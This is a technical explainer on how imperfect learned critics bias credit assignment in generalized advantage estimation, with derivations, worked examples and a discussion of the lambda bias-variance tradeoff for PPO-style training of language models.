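# Biased credit from imperfect learned critics in generalized advantage estimation

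## What does a critic do, and how does generalized advantage estimation use it?

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the agent, by trial and reward. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a chess position, the joint angles of a robot, or a half-written answer. It takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and moves to a new state. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the record of its states, actions and rewards is a trajectory. The policy, or actor, is the rule that chooses an action given the state. In current systems it is usually a neural network that gives every available action a probability, and the agent samples its action from those probabilities.

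The return from a given step is the total reward from that step to the end of the episode. Many algorithms discount distant rewards by multiplying a reward l steps ahead by gamma^l, where gamma, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The value of a state, V(s), is the average return the current policy collects from that state, with the same discounting. It depends on the policy as well as the state, so a chess position that a strong player nearly always wins may have a low value for a beginner.

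### Making better-than-average actions more likely

A policy-gradient method collects trajectories with the current policy and then adjusts the network's parameters so that actions with good consequences become more probable. The simplest case is REINFORCE, an algorithm that Williams published in 1992 and that Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out step by step. For each action in a trajectory, REINFORCE computes the gradient of log pi(a_t | s_t), the direction in which a small change of the parameters most increases the probability of action a_t in state s_t. It then moves the parameters along

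sum over t of w_t × gradient of log pi(a_t | s_t)

where the weight w_t is the return that followed the action. Rewards from before the action drop out, since the action could not have influenced them.

Averaged over many episodes, this update points towards higher expected return, but a single episode gives a noisy estimate because the return after an action also depends on the policy's later choices and on randomness in the environment. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) note in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that this noise grows with the length of the task. For example, a strong opening in a game gets a low return if the agent loses through later mistakes, and a blunder gets a high return if luck makes up for it. These errors average out over enough episodes, but that may take more episodes than it is practical to collect.

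The algorithm can easily remove part of the noise by subtracting a baseline from the return. A baseline is any quantity that does not depend on the action taken. Subtracting it leaves the expected update unchanged because the probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to one, so equal pushes on every action, weighted by how often the policy takes each one, cancel out. The natural baseline is V(s), since the return minus V(s) measures how much better or worse the episode went from that state than it usually does.

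The advantage of an action is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following the policy, and V(s) is the expected return from following the policy from state s. When the advantage is the weight, the update raises the probability of an action exactly when the action is better than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Schulman and colleagues say this choice also gives almost the lowest variance possible. However, the advantage is unknown because V is unknown.

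### The critic and its one-step surprise

Actor-critic methods train a second network, the critic, to predict the value of each state. The algorithm can use this prediction, V-hat(s), as a baseline, which adds no bias to the policy update however inaccurate the prediction is. It can also use the prediction in place of rewards it has not yet observed, which is called bootstrapping, and then the critic's errors can bias the update.

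Both uses appear in the temporal-difference residual, or TD residual:

delta_t = r_t + gamma V-hat(s_{t+1}) − V-hat(s_t)

Before the action, the critic predicts V-hat(s_t). One step later, the reward r_t and the critic's prediction from the new state together give a second estimate, and the residual delta_t is the second estimate minus the first. A positive residual means the step turned out better than the critic predicted. No reward remains after an episode ends, so the algorithm sets V-hat to zero there. If the critic is exactly right, the average of delta_t over the possible next states is the advantage of a_t, so the algorithm can grade an action after one step instead of waiting for the episode to end.

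### From one step to many

A more cautious algorithm can wait longer before it trusts the critic. Using two real rewards gives the estimate

A_t^(2) = r_t + gamma r_{t+1} + gamma^2 V-hat(s_{t+2}) − V-hat(s_t)

and the k-step estimate A_t^(k) uses k real rewards and then the critic's prediction for whatever comes after. Each k-step estimate is also a discounted sum of k TD residuals, delta_t + gamma delta_{t+1} + … + gamma^(k−1) delta_{t+k−1}, because every intermediate prediction occurs once with a plus and once with a minus and disappears. Short estimates carry little noise but lean on the critic. Long ones lean on luck.

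Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) takes a weighted average of all these estimates, with weights set by a parameter lambda between 0 and 1. The one-step estimate gets weight (1 − lambda), the two-step estimate gets (1 − lambda) lambda, and so on, with each weight lambda times the previous one. When an episode has D steps left, the full-length estimate, which uses no bootstrapping, gets all the remaining weight, lambda^(D−1), so that the weights sum to one (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026, *To Critic Or Not To Critic*).

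The average collapses into something much simpler. The residual l steps ahead occurs in every estimate longer than l steps, and the weights of those estimates add up to lambda^l. Hence

A_t = delta_t + (gamma lambda) delta_{t+1} + (gamma lambda)^2 delta_{t+2} + …

or, as a recursion,

A_t = delta_t + gamma lambda A_{t+1}

Here A_t is the estimate for one sampled action, and A(s_t, a_t) is the true advantage. In practice, as in Murphy's pseudocode, a program computes the estimates in one backward pass from the last step of the episode, which adds negligible computation beyond running the critic.

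At lambda = 0, A_t is just the first residual, delta_t, so the action's credit consists of one real reward plus the change in the critic's prediction. At lambda = 1, the later predictions cancel and A_t is the Monte Carlo return (the reward actually collected from that step on, discounted by gamma) minus V-hat(s_t), so the critic serves only as a baseline. Values in between trade variance, which averages out with more data, against bias, which does not. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more dangerous because, even with unlimited samples, it can lead training to a policy that is not a local optimum.

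The formula predates the name "generalized advantage estimation". Schulman and colleagues credit it to Wawrzyński (2009) and to Kimura and Kobayashi (1998), whose paper *An Analysis of Actor/Critic Algorithms Using Eligibility Traces* has the phrase "imperfect value function" in its subtitle. With an eligibility trace, the program keeps a fading record of recent actions and applies each new TD residual to all of them. This gives the same credit as looking ahead from each action to the residuals that follow. Kimura and Kobayashi later showed in a Japanese journal (木村 and 小林, 2000, *Actorに適正度の履歴を用いたActor-Criticアルゴリズム*) that this kind of actor extends REINFORCE to tasks with no end, with the critic supplying the baseline. Schulman and colleagues claim the general analysis as new, and it let them use the estimator with large batches of data and with neural networks for both actor and critic.

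### The training loop

Training alternates between updating the policy and updating the critic. The current policy generates a batch of trajectories, the critic predicts a value for every state in them, and the program computes the residuals and advantages. It then updates the policy, trains the critic on the same batch, and collects new data with the updated policy.

Fitting the critic is ordinary regression. Schulman and colleagues used the discounted return that followed each state as its target and minimized the squared difference between prediction and target. Any single return is noisy, but the prediction that minimizes expected squared error is the mean return from the state, which is the state's value. The alternative is a bootstrapped target, the old prediction plus the GAE advantage, V-hat(s_t) + A_t, which mixes observed reward with the critic's own earlier output. They also tried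 this and noticed no difference in performance on their simulated robots.

Bootstrapped targets have since become common in software for language models. *Hista and Numca* (2026) describes them as the method of three popular frameworks, TRL, verl and OpenRLHF. The program holds the target fixed during the critic's update, so that the critic moves towards the target and not the reverse. The policy and the critic can also use different values of lambda. Wei and colleagues use the term "decoupled GAE" for giving the critic its own lambda, typically 1. A value of 1 makes the critic's targets plain Monte Carlo returns.

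Schulman and colleagues compute the advantages with the critic as it was before its refit, and they explain why with an extreme case. If the critic were refitted first and fitted the batch perfectly, r_t + gamma V-hat(s_{t+1}) would equal V-hat(s_t) at every step. All the residuals and advantages would then be zero, and the policy would learn nothing from the batch. A milder overfit would shrink the residuals rather than eliminate them, because the critic's predictions would already partly reflect the batch's outcomes. Some implementations update both networks in a single step from one combined loss. Murphy's general actor-critic algorithm does this, but it still computes the advantages before the update and treats them as constants.

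For the policy's step Schulman and colleagues used trust region policy optimization, which caps how far the action probabilities may move in one update. Its successor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), dates from 2017 and gets a similar effect more cheaply. PPO takes the ratio rho_t of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that collected the data, and maximizes the average of

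min( rho_t A_t , clip(rho_t, 1 − epsilon, 1 + epsilon) A_t )

where clip confines the ratio to a narrow band around 1 whose width epsilon sets. If A_t is positive, the objective stops growing once the action has become 1 + epsilon times as probable as before; if A_t is negative, it stops growing once the probability has fallen to 1 − epsilon times its old level. The update therefore has no incentive to push an action further on the strength of one batch. Clipping limits the size of the step. It does nothing to correct the sign of A_t, which comes straight from GAE.

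### When the agent writes text

PPO and its variants are the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms for large language models, according to *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026). *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) describes the usual setup. The state is the prompt plus the response so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. The next state is the same text with that token added, so the environment adds no randomness. The reward comes when the response is complete, and all earlier rewards are zero. Gamma is commonly 1.

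If the final reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, V(s) is the probability that a response beginning with s will end up correct, and a token's true advantage is the amount by which it changes that probability, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *TPPO*. They measured these changes by having a model finish the same partial solution many times and counting the successes. In one response, the false claim that x = 0 was an equation's only solution lowered the probability of success by 0.992, so a few words can account for nearly all of a failure.

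A critic is attractive because it can in principle identify, from a single response, which of hundreds of tokens ruined the answer. Its main rival, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has no critic. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt, compares their rewards, and gives every token in a response the same advantage. Wei and colleagues report that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, but that strong recent results have revived interest in them. A critic's training data are coarse, however. With Monte Carlo targets, every state in a response gets the same target, 1 or 0, so the critic can learn that some prefixes are more promising than others only by averaging over many responses.

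### Three tokens by hand

Suppose a response has three tokens, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, gamma = 1, and the critic is exactly right. The first token is equally likely to be a good opening, from which the policy succeeds 80% of the time, or a weak one, from which it succeeds 20% of the time, so the value of the starting state is 0.5. After the good opening, the second token is sound 80% of the time, which raises the chance of success to 0.9. The other 20% of the time it is a mistake, which leaves a 0.4 chance that the last token is right. The average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8.

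Suppose the policy opens well, slips, and then gets the answer right anyway.

| Token | V-hat before | V-hat after | Reward | delta_t | A_t at lambda = 0 | A_t at lambda = 0.95 | A_t at lambda = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: good opening | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.46 | +0.5 |
| 2: slip | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.17 | +0.2 |
| 3: right answer | 0.4 | 0 (end) | 1 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |

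The recursion gives the column for lambda = 0.95, starting from the last token, which gets 0.6. The slip gets −0.4 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.17, and the opening gets 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.17 = 0.4615. The weighted average gives the same result for the opening. The one-, two- and three-step estimates are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.5, and their weights are 0.05, 0.0475 and 0.9025, so the weighted sum is 0.4615.

In the second row, the slip halved the chance of success, yet it receives positive credit at lambda = 0.95 and lambda = 1 because a lucky last token followed it. Had the last token been wrong, as it is 60% of the time, the slip would have received −0.78 at lambda = 0.95 and −0.8 at lambda = 1. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives −0.4 in both cases, which is the slip's true advantage. Lambda = 0 assigns that value without any averaging. So when the critic is exactly right, a larger lambda only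 adds noise to the advantage estimates for this policy, and raising it can help only if V-hat is wrong.

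## What enters the update when the critic is wrong?

No trained critic is exactly right, so write its prediction for a state as

V-hat(s) = V(s) + e(s)

where V(s) is the true value under the policy that collected the data and e(s) is the critic error. The error is positive where the critic is too optimistic and negative where it is too pessimistic. At terminal states it is zero. Substituting this expression into GAE shows what a wrong critic adds to each action's credit. The steps are plain algebra from the definitions, so the result holds for any critic, whatever caused its errors.

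### Substituting the error into GAE

One TD residual contains two predictions and therefore two errors:

delta_t = [r_t + gamma V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)] + gamma e(s_{t+1}) − e(s_t)

The bracket is the residual of an exactly right critic, which averages to the true advantage A(s_t, a_t). At every later step the bracket averages to zero, because the policy samples those actions itself, and a policy's own actions are on average exactly as good as its average behaviour. GAE's weighted sum of the brackets therefore averages to A(s_t, a_t) at every lambda, and any lasting distortion must come from the errors. They contribute

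sum over l from 0 of (gamma lambda)^l × [gamma e(s_{t+l+1}) − e(s_{t+l})]

Every state after s_t occurs in this sum twice. The error at s_{t+1} has weight +gamma as the outcome of action a_t, and weight −gamma lambda as the starting point of the next step, which leaves gamma(1 − lambda). The error at s_{t+2} has weights +gamma^2 lambda and −(gamma lambda)^2, which leaves gamma^2 lambda (1 − lambda). In general the error l steps ahead keeps the weight gamma^l lambda^(l−1) (1 − lambda). Only e(s_t) occurs once, with weight −1. So the expected estimate is

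E[A_t given s_t, a_t] = A(s_t, a_t) − e(s_t) + B(s_t, a_t)

with

B(s_t, a_t) = sum over l from 1 of gamma^l lambda^(l−1) (1 − lambda) E[e(s_{t+l}) given s_t, a_t]

Here E[… given s_t, a_t] is the average over all possible outcomes after the agent takes a_t in s_t and then follows the policy.

We can check this formula with the k-step estimates. The k-step estimate uses the critic only at s_t and s_{t+k}, so its error is gamma^k e(s_{t+k}) − e(s_t). GAE weights that estimate by (1 − lambda) lambda^(k−1), and summing the weighted errors over k gives the same formula.

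The result is in print, though not prominently. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SeeUPO*, derive exactly this identity in an appendix to a paper on training language-model agents over many turns. *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (2026), which concerns agents that choose several sub-actions at once, has the sum in its uncollected form. Each term there carries an extra weight for the sub-action, and setting that weight to 1 gives plain GAE. (An earlier lemma in the same appendix has the signs of the two errors reversed, so the proposition on critic error is the one to use.)

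### The error in the current state cancels

The term −e(s_t) is the same for every action in s_t, so it acts as a baseline and drops out of the expected update, however large it is.

With only two actions, A and B, the expected update from state s_t is

(expected credit of A − expected credit of B) × gradient of pi(A | s_t)

Subtracting e(s_t) from both credits does not change their difference, so a critic can be badly wrong about the state in which the agent acts without affecting the average update. In *Loaded DiCE*, Farquhar, Whiteson and Foerster (2019) make the same distinction between a critic used as a baseline and one used in place of future reward.

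Schulman and colleagues call an advantage estimator gamma-just if multiplying it by the gradient of log pi(a_t | s_t) and averaging gives the same result as using the true discounted advantage. The estimator need not equal the advantage, even on average. They prove that an estimator is gamma-just if it is an unbiased estimate of Q(s_t, a_t) minus any function of what happened before a_t. GAE at lambda = 1 has this form whatever the critic predicts, since it is the observed return minus V-hat(s_t).

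"High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation" states that for lambda = 0 the estimator is gamma-just only if the critic equals the true value function. This condition is slightly too strict, because the update is also unbiased whenever B(s, a), the bias of the advantage estimate, is the same for all actions in each state. A critic that overrates every state by the same amount, in a task that never ends, satisfies this looser condition at any lambda. If episodes can end, even a uniform error biases the update, because some actions end the episode sooner than others. The bias in the update therefore comes from differences between the errors that follow one action and the errors that follow another.

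A gamma-just estimator is defined relative to the discounted advantage, so it can still give a biased policy gradient when the goal is to maximize undiscounted total reward.

### The errors in later states act as a hidden reward

The weight in B splits into two factors:

gamma^l lambda^(l−1) (1 − lambda) = gamma(1 − lambda) × (gamma lambda)^(l−1)

This makes B the expected discounted return the policy would collect if the environment gave a reward of gamma(1 − lambda) e(s') for each state s' it entered, with a discount of gamma lambda per step. The expected GAE update is therefore the sum of two updates, one for the real reward with discount gamma and one for this extra reward with discount gamma lambda. The extra reward is positive for entering an overrated state and negative for entering an underrated one. It does not appear in any log of the episode because it exists only in the credit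 that GAE computes.

Keane and Gao (2022), in *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines*, come close to this reading by rearranging GAE. They write the estimate as the sum of the real rewards plus gamma(1 − lambda) V-hat(s') for each state s' entered, all discounted by gamma lambda per step, minus V-hat(s_t). The added terms contain the critic's whole prediction, which is the true value plus the error. The true-value part belongs there because discounting real rewards by gamma lambda instead of gamma undercounts the later ones, and adding gamma(1 − lambda) V(s') restores, on average, exactly what the steeper discount removes. The error part doesn't restore any of the missing reward, so all of it is bias.

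With gamma = 0.99, real reward counts over roughly 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 steps. With lambda = 0.95, the hidden reward is discounted by gamma × lambda = 0.9405 per step, so its horizon is about 17 steps. It therefore mainly credits actions taken shortly before the agent enters the misjudged state. Overrating a state by 1 adds a bonus of only 0.0495 when the agent enters it.

When gamma is 1 and many steps remain, the weights (1 − lambda) lambda^(l−1) sum to 1, so B is a weighted average of the critic's errors in future states. Under these weights, those states are on average 1/(1 − lambda) steps ahead, which is 20 steps at lambda = 0.95 and 100 at lambda = 0.99.

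### How a worse action can win

Suppose the agent chooses between actions A and B, with gamma = 1. After either action, it passes through K states with no reward. The last step then gives a reward of 1 if the agent chose A and 0.6 if it chose B, so A is better by 0.4. The critic predicts 0.5 in every state that follows A and 0.9 in every state that follows B. Its errors are −0.5 on A's branch and +0.3 on B's.

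The residuals show how the credit arises. Choosing A produces a first residual of 0.5 − V-hat(s_t). Then come residuals of zero, since the prediction does not change, and a last residual of 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 when the reward arrives. Choosing B produces 0.9 − V-hat(s_t), then zeros, then 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. GAE multiplies the last residual by lambda^K, so the credits are

A: 0.5 − V-hat(s_t) + 0.5 lambda^K

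B: 0.9 − V-hat(s_t) − 0.3 lambda^K

and A's credit minus B's is

−0.4 + 0.8 lambda^K = 0.4 (2 lambda^K − 1)

At lambda = 1 this equals the true gap of 0.4. At any lower lambda it decreases as K grows and turns negative once lambda^K falls below one half, which first happens at K = 14 for lambda = 0.95, K = 69 for lambda = 0.99 and K = 693 for lambda = 0.999.

| Steps K before the reward | lambda = 0.95 | lambda = 0.99 | lambda = 0.999 | lambda = 1 |
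|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.360 | +0.392 | +0.399 | +0.400 |
| 10 | +0.079 | +0.324 | +0.392 | +0.400 |
| 50 | −0.338 | +0.084 | +0.361 | +0.400 |
| 100 | −0.395 | −0.107 | +0.324 | +0.400 |
| 1,000 | −0.400 | −0.400 | −0.106 | +0.400 |

Where the entry is negative, the expected update makes the worse action more likely. The example is deterministic after the action is chosen, so collecting more episodes would not correct the sign.

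The critic's mistake does come to light, in the last residual. The trouble is that GAE passes only lambda^K of that correction back to the choice that needed it, while the first residual, which contains the mistake, counts in full. For any pair of actions with this structure the credit gap is

lambda^K × (true gap) + (1 − lambda^K) × (gap between the critic's predictions)

so lambda and K together decide how far the agent learns from the outcome and how far from the critic's opinion.

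If the critic's predictions on both branches became correct after m states, the same formula would hold with m in place of K, however much later the reward came. A critic that is wrong for five steps and then right leaves A ahead by 0.22 at lambda = 0.95, even if the reward is a thousand steps away. The original example is therefore a worst case for long tasks, because its critic stays wrong until the end. It is still relevant to language models, which receive a single reward at the end of a long response.

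A biased update can also point the right way. If the critic had predicted 1 after A and 0.2 after B, it would have underrated B's branch by 0.4, and A's lead in credit would have grown from 0.4 towards 0.8, so the update would have favoured the better action more strongly. A theorem in *All-Action Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that bias in the gradient can speed learning up or slow it down, depending on whether the bias points along the true gradient or against it. If the bias stays small relative to the true gradient, every step is still guaranteed to bring expected improvement. The theorem assumes that the objective is a smooth concave function of the policy's parameters, which is not true of neural networks, so it is only a guide to the direction of the effect.

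### Brief errors and lasting errors

The A/B example depends on errors that persist. If the critic instead misjudges only the first state after the action, that error has a weight of 0.05 at gamma = 1 and lambda = 0.95, and A's lead falls from 0.40 to 0.36. Errors in that state alone would have to total 8 points across the two branches to reverse the ranking, on a task where no reward exceeds 1. A total of 0.8 is enough if the errors persist.

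For an error of constant size c in every state after the action, the weights form a geometric series. With no end to the episode, B adds up to

c × gamma(1 − lambda) / (1 − gamma lambda)

| gamma | lambda | Weight of an error in the next state only | Weight of an error that never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.0495 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |
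| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |
| any | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Raising lambda from 0 to 0.95 cuts the influence of a brief error by a factor of 20, but that of a lasting error by only about a sixth. With gamma = 1, a lasting error keeps its full weight at every lambda below 1, then has zero weight at lambda = 1. This jump comes from assuming that the episode never ends. If the error lasts K steps, its weight at gamma = 1 is 1 − lambda^K, which falls smoothly to zero as lambda rises to 1. For example, a 1,000-step error at lambda = 0.999 still has a weight of 0.63.

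Hu and colleagues turn the same decomposition into a worst-case bound. If no error exceeds e_max in size, the expected estimate differs from the true advantage by at most

e_max × (1 + gamma − 2 gamma lambda) / (1 − gamma lambda)

At gamma = 0.99 and lambda = 0.95, the bound is 1.83 e_max. This includes the critic's error in the current state, which does not affect the expected update. Without that error, the bound is 0.83 e_max, the same as in the table, and it goes to zero at lambda = 1. The full bound tends to e_max as lambda approaches 1 only because it includes the current-state error, so this limit does not imply that some bias is unavoidable. The bound does show that lasting bias is limited in proportion to the critic's errors.

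How long an error keeps the same sign matters as much as its size, but the critic's training loss measures only size. Suppose two critics are both wrong by 0.5 in every state on a branch, so their squared errors are identical. One critic's errors all have the same sign, and the other's alternate between +0.5 and −0.5 at each step. At gamma = 1 and lambda = 0.95 over a long branch, the steady error contributes 0.5 to B and the alternating error contributes 0.5 × (1 − lambda)/(1 + lambda), or about 0.013. Here, the systematic errors of a miscalibrated critic contribute nearly 40 times as much to B as errors that keep changing sign.

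Schulman and colleagues left for future work the question of how the critic's error relates to the error in the policy gradient, because the answer might allow a better objective for fitting the critic. The formula for B partly answers this question. It shows that the policy gradient is sensitive to errors that differ between the branches following different actions and that persist along a branch. Squared error gives no extra weight to errors with either property.

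### Why shaping is harmless only at lambda = 1

Another route to the same result goes through reward shaping, the practice of adding artificial rewards to make a task easier to learn. Badly chosen artificial rewards can teach the agent the wrong task. Ng, Harada and Russell identified a safe form in 1999. Pick any function Phi of the state and replace each reward r_t with

r_t + gamma Phi(s_{t+1}) − Phi(s_t)

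Shaping adds gamma Phi(s') to the reward when the agent enters state s' and subtracts Phi(s') when it leaves. The subtraction comes one step later, so it is discounted to gamma Phi(s') and the two terms cancel. Over a whole episode, with Phi zero at the end, only −Phi(s_t) for the starting state remains, and that is a baseline. The advantages, the policy gradient and the best policy therefore do not change, even if Phi is inaccurate.

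Schulman and colleagues observe that if Phi is the critic's prediction V-hat, the shaped reward is the TD residual. GAE is therefore the return from shaped rewards under the steeper discount gamma lambda. At lambda = 1, this discount matches the one in the shaping formula, so the V-hat terms for later states cancel and the critic's quality has no effect on the average update. At any lower lambda, entering s' still adds gamma V-hat(s'), but the next step subtracts only gamma lambda V-hat(s'). This leaves gamma(1 − lambda) V-hat(s') for every state the agent enters, which is the same term as in Keane and Gao's rearrangement.

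Schulman and colleagues use the response function to explain why one might choose a discount that breaks the guarantee. This function measures how much an action changes the expected reward l steps later. In many tasks the response is spread over a long time, and noise from the intervening steps makes it hard to detect. Shaping the reward with the true value function moves the entire response into the first step, after which the expected shaped reward is zero whatever the action was. Cutting off the later terms with a steeper discount then removes noise without losing any signal.

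With an imperfect critic, only part of the response to an action appears in the first step's shaped reward. The expected shaped reward l steps later is E[gamma e(s_{t+l+1}) − e(s_{t+l}) | s_t, a_t], which generally depends on the action. The steeper discount shrinks this remainder along with the noise. In the A/B example, the remainder is the pair of final residuals, +0.5 and −0.3. Treating the bias as a hidden reward or as an underweighted late correction gives the same number.

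*Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2021) finds the same factor in a different setting. It uses a heuristic, a fixed guess at the long-run value of each state, and a mixing coefficient lambda to build a reshaped problem with a shorter horizon, in which the heuristic replaces part of the long-term information. Its main theorem splits a policy's shortfall in the original problem into its shortfall in the reshaped problem and a bias. The bias includes gamma(1 − lambda)/(1 − gamma) times the average gap, over the states that the policy enters, between the heuristic and the best achievable value in the reshaped problem. The theorem concerns a policy's performance over a whole task, whereas B describes one update, but this term's contribution per state entered has the same scale, gamma(1 − lambda), and the factor 1/(1 − gamma) accumulates it over the task's horizon.

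The same work concludes that only the relative ordering of states under the heuristic matters, not their absolute values. For GAE, the first claim needs qualifying because the size of a misordering also matters. If the critic in the A/B example predicted 0.50 after A and 0.51 after B, its ordering would be wrong, but at lambda = 0.95 action A would still receive more credit until K = 73.

### Where the formula stops applying

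The derivation assumes that e is a function of the state, fixed before the batch is collected. If the algorithm refits the critic to the batch before estimating advantages, V-hat(s_t) depends on what happened after a_t. The term −e(s_t) then stops being a baseline and starts to cancel real signal, as in the overfitting case that Schulman and colleagues warn about. The formula also describes only one update at a time. Each refit changes e and therefore the hidden reward, so a reversal like the one in the table lasts only as long as the error that causes it.

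V and A are both defined for the policy that produced the data. When the policy changes, the true values change, so the critic acquires new errors even if its parameters stay the same. If the trajectories come from an older policy, the exact residuals at later steps no longer average to zero, which adds a bias that B does not include. *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* reports an experiment that trained the critic on a buffer of older data. The buffer could improve the critic's estimates of which sub-actions mattered, but the added bias harmed the policy gradient enough to lower performance, and the remaining experiments used only fresh data.

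The sum in B also assumes that the trajectory runs to its end. If the program stops collecting after n steps and bootstraps from the critic's prediction for the last state, no later term offsets the error in that prediction, so it keeps its full weight of gamma^n lambda^(n−1). At lambda = 1 this weight is gamma^n, so the guarantee for lambda = 1 holds only for complete episodes.

The result applies to averages and to updates proportional to the credit. In a finite batch, a large e(s_t) adds variance even though it adds no bias. If the critic predicts zero for the state where the agent chooses between A and B, then at lambda = 1 the credits are +1 for A and +0.6 for B. The update therefore raises the probability of whichever action the agent sampled, and A gains on B only because its credit is larger.

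Because PPO's clipped objective is not proportional to the credit, a state-dependent offset does not drop out of it. Hu and colleagues prove this for critic-free methods that compare each response with the average of its group, so the baseline is off by V(s_t) − V(s_0). The term −e(s_t) in GAE is the same kind of offset.

A critic error that cancels exactly in the plain policy gradient can still change how far PPO moves on one batch of data. Suppose that, with the same two actions, the policy chooses A 10% of the time, lambda is 1, and PPO's clipping width is 0.2. The value of the state is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, so a correct critic gives A a credit of +0.36 and B a credit of −0.04. A critic that predicts zero gives +1 and +0.6. The difference is 0.4 in both cases, so the first gradient step is the same. But PPO takes several steps on each batch, and the gain from A stops growing when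 A's probability reaches 1.2 times its old level, or 12%. With the correct critic, B's credit is negative, so the objective keeps rising until B's probability falls to 0.8 times its old level, which leaves A at 28%. With the critic that predicts zero, B's credit is positive, so taking more probability from B lowers the objective, and the best point is A at 12%.

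## What does lambda buy, and what does it cost?

Lowering lambda gives the critic's errors more weight in each action's credit, as the formula for B shows. It also reduces noise, which is the reason to set lambda below 1.

### Noise under an exact critic

When the critic is exact, V(s_{t+1}) is already the average of everything that can follow from s_{t+1}. The next residual, delta_{t+1}, therefore averages to zero from that state whether delta_t was large or small, so the two are uncorrelated. The same holds for any other pair of residuals. The variance of a weighted sum of uncorrelated terms is the sum of their variances with each weight squared. Sherstan, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods*, prove this as a recursion:

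variance from s_t = average of [ delta_t^2 + (gamma lambda)^2 × variance from s_{t+1} ]

Their result concerns the lambda-return, which is the GAE estimate plus V-hat(s_t). Adding a number that the state fixes does not change the variance, so the recursion applies to GAE as well. If every residual has the same variance kappa and the episode is long, the recursion adds up to

kappa × (1 + (gamma lambda)^2 + (gamma lambda)^4 + …) = kappa / (1 − (gamma lambda)^2)

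At gamma = 1, this is about 10 times the variance of one residual for lambda = 0.95 and about 50 times for lambda = 0.99.

A trained critic is not exact, and its residuals can be correlated. Sherstan and colleagues show that the recursion degrades gently: if the critic's squared error in a state and a related covariance term both stay below some epsilon, the recursion is off by at most 3 epsilon there. Daley, White and Machado (2024), in *Averaging n-step Returns Reduces Variance in Reinforcement Learning*, instead assume that every pair of residuals has the same correlation rho, between 0 and 1. Their model gives GAE a variance of

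kappa × [ (1 − rho) / (1 − (gamma lambda)^2) + rho / (1 − gamma lambda)^2 ]

| lambda | gamma = 1, rho = 0 | gamma = 0.99, rho = 0 | gamma = 1, rho = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 14.7 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 8.7 | 49 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 25 | 1,045 |

The entries are multiples of kappa. Even a slight positive correlation makes a high lambda much more expensive.

The correlation can also be negative, which this model excludes. In the A/B example, the first residual after B was 0.3 too high and the last was −0.3. When a later residual cancels an earlier error like this, a higher lambda can reduce noise. Daley and colleagues give an extreme case, a task with zero reward everywhere and a critic that starts with random predictions. The Monte Carlo return has no variance, while a one-step estimate varies with the critic's random predictions. They still expect one-step estimates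 to be much less noisy in practice, and they report that measurements in real environments fall within the range of their model.

Their main theorem explains why GAE averages many estimates instead of using a single k. Any weighted average of k-step returns has strictly lower variance than the single k-step return with the same worst-case bias, unless the residuals are perfectly correlated. At gamma = 1 and lambda = 0.95, the matching single estimate is the 20-step one. With uncorrelated residuals, its variance is 20 kappa, about twice that of GAE. The two biases match only in the worst case. In the A/B example with K = 14, the 20-step estimate would include the final reward in full and rank A first by the true margin of 0.4, whereas GAE at lambda = 0.95 puts B slightly ahead.

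### Why the noise matters for long responses

For a language model with a 0-or-1 reward, an exact critic and gamma = 1, the variances of all the residuals in a response add up to the variance of the final reward, which is at most 0.25, so the total noise does not grow with length. But a longer response divides this total among more tokens, so the advantage of a typical token shrinks.

In a response of 1,000 equally important tokens with an even chance of success, each residual has a variance of 0.25/1,000, so a typical token changes the chance of success by about 0.016. At lambda = 1, the later tokens add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the first token's credit, about 32 times the signal. At lambda = 0.95, the noise is about 0.048, or three times the signal. Averaging the noise down to the size of the signal would take about 1,000 independent samples of the same choice at lambda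 = 1 and about nine at lambda = 0.95.

The false claim that Wang and colleagues measured shows that some tokens matter more than others. At lambda = 1, every earlier token in that response receives the whole drop in the chance of success as part of its credit. At lambda = 0.95, a token 100 steps earlier receives only 0.6% of it. This reduction is the benefit of a low lambda, but the same factor, lambda^l, also shrinks the late correction when the critic is wrong. GAE gives a late residual the same weight whether it is noise from a later action or the first evidence that the critic misjudged an earlier state.

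### The values that worked in 2015

Schulman and colleagues looked for the best compromise by experiment. Their simplest task was cart-pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The policy was linear, the critic was a network with one hidden layer of 20 units, and each batch held 20 episodes of at most 1,000 steps. Over 21 random seeds with gamma at 0.99, the policy improved fastest for lambda between 0.92 and 0.98. When they also varied gamma and compared performance after 20 updates, the best values of lambda were between 0.92 and 0.99.

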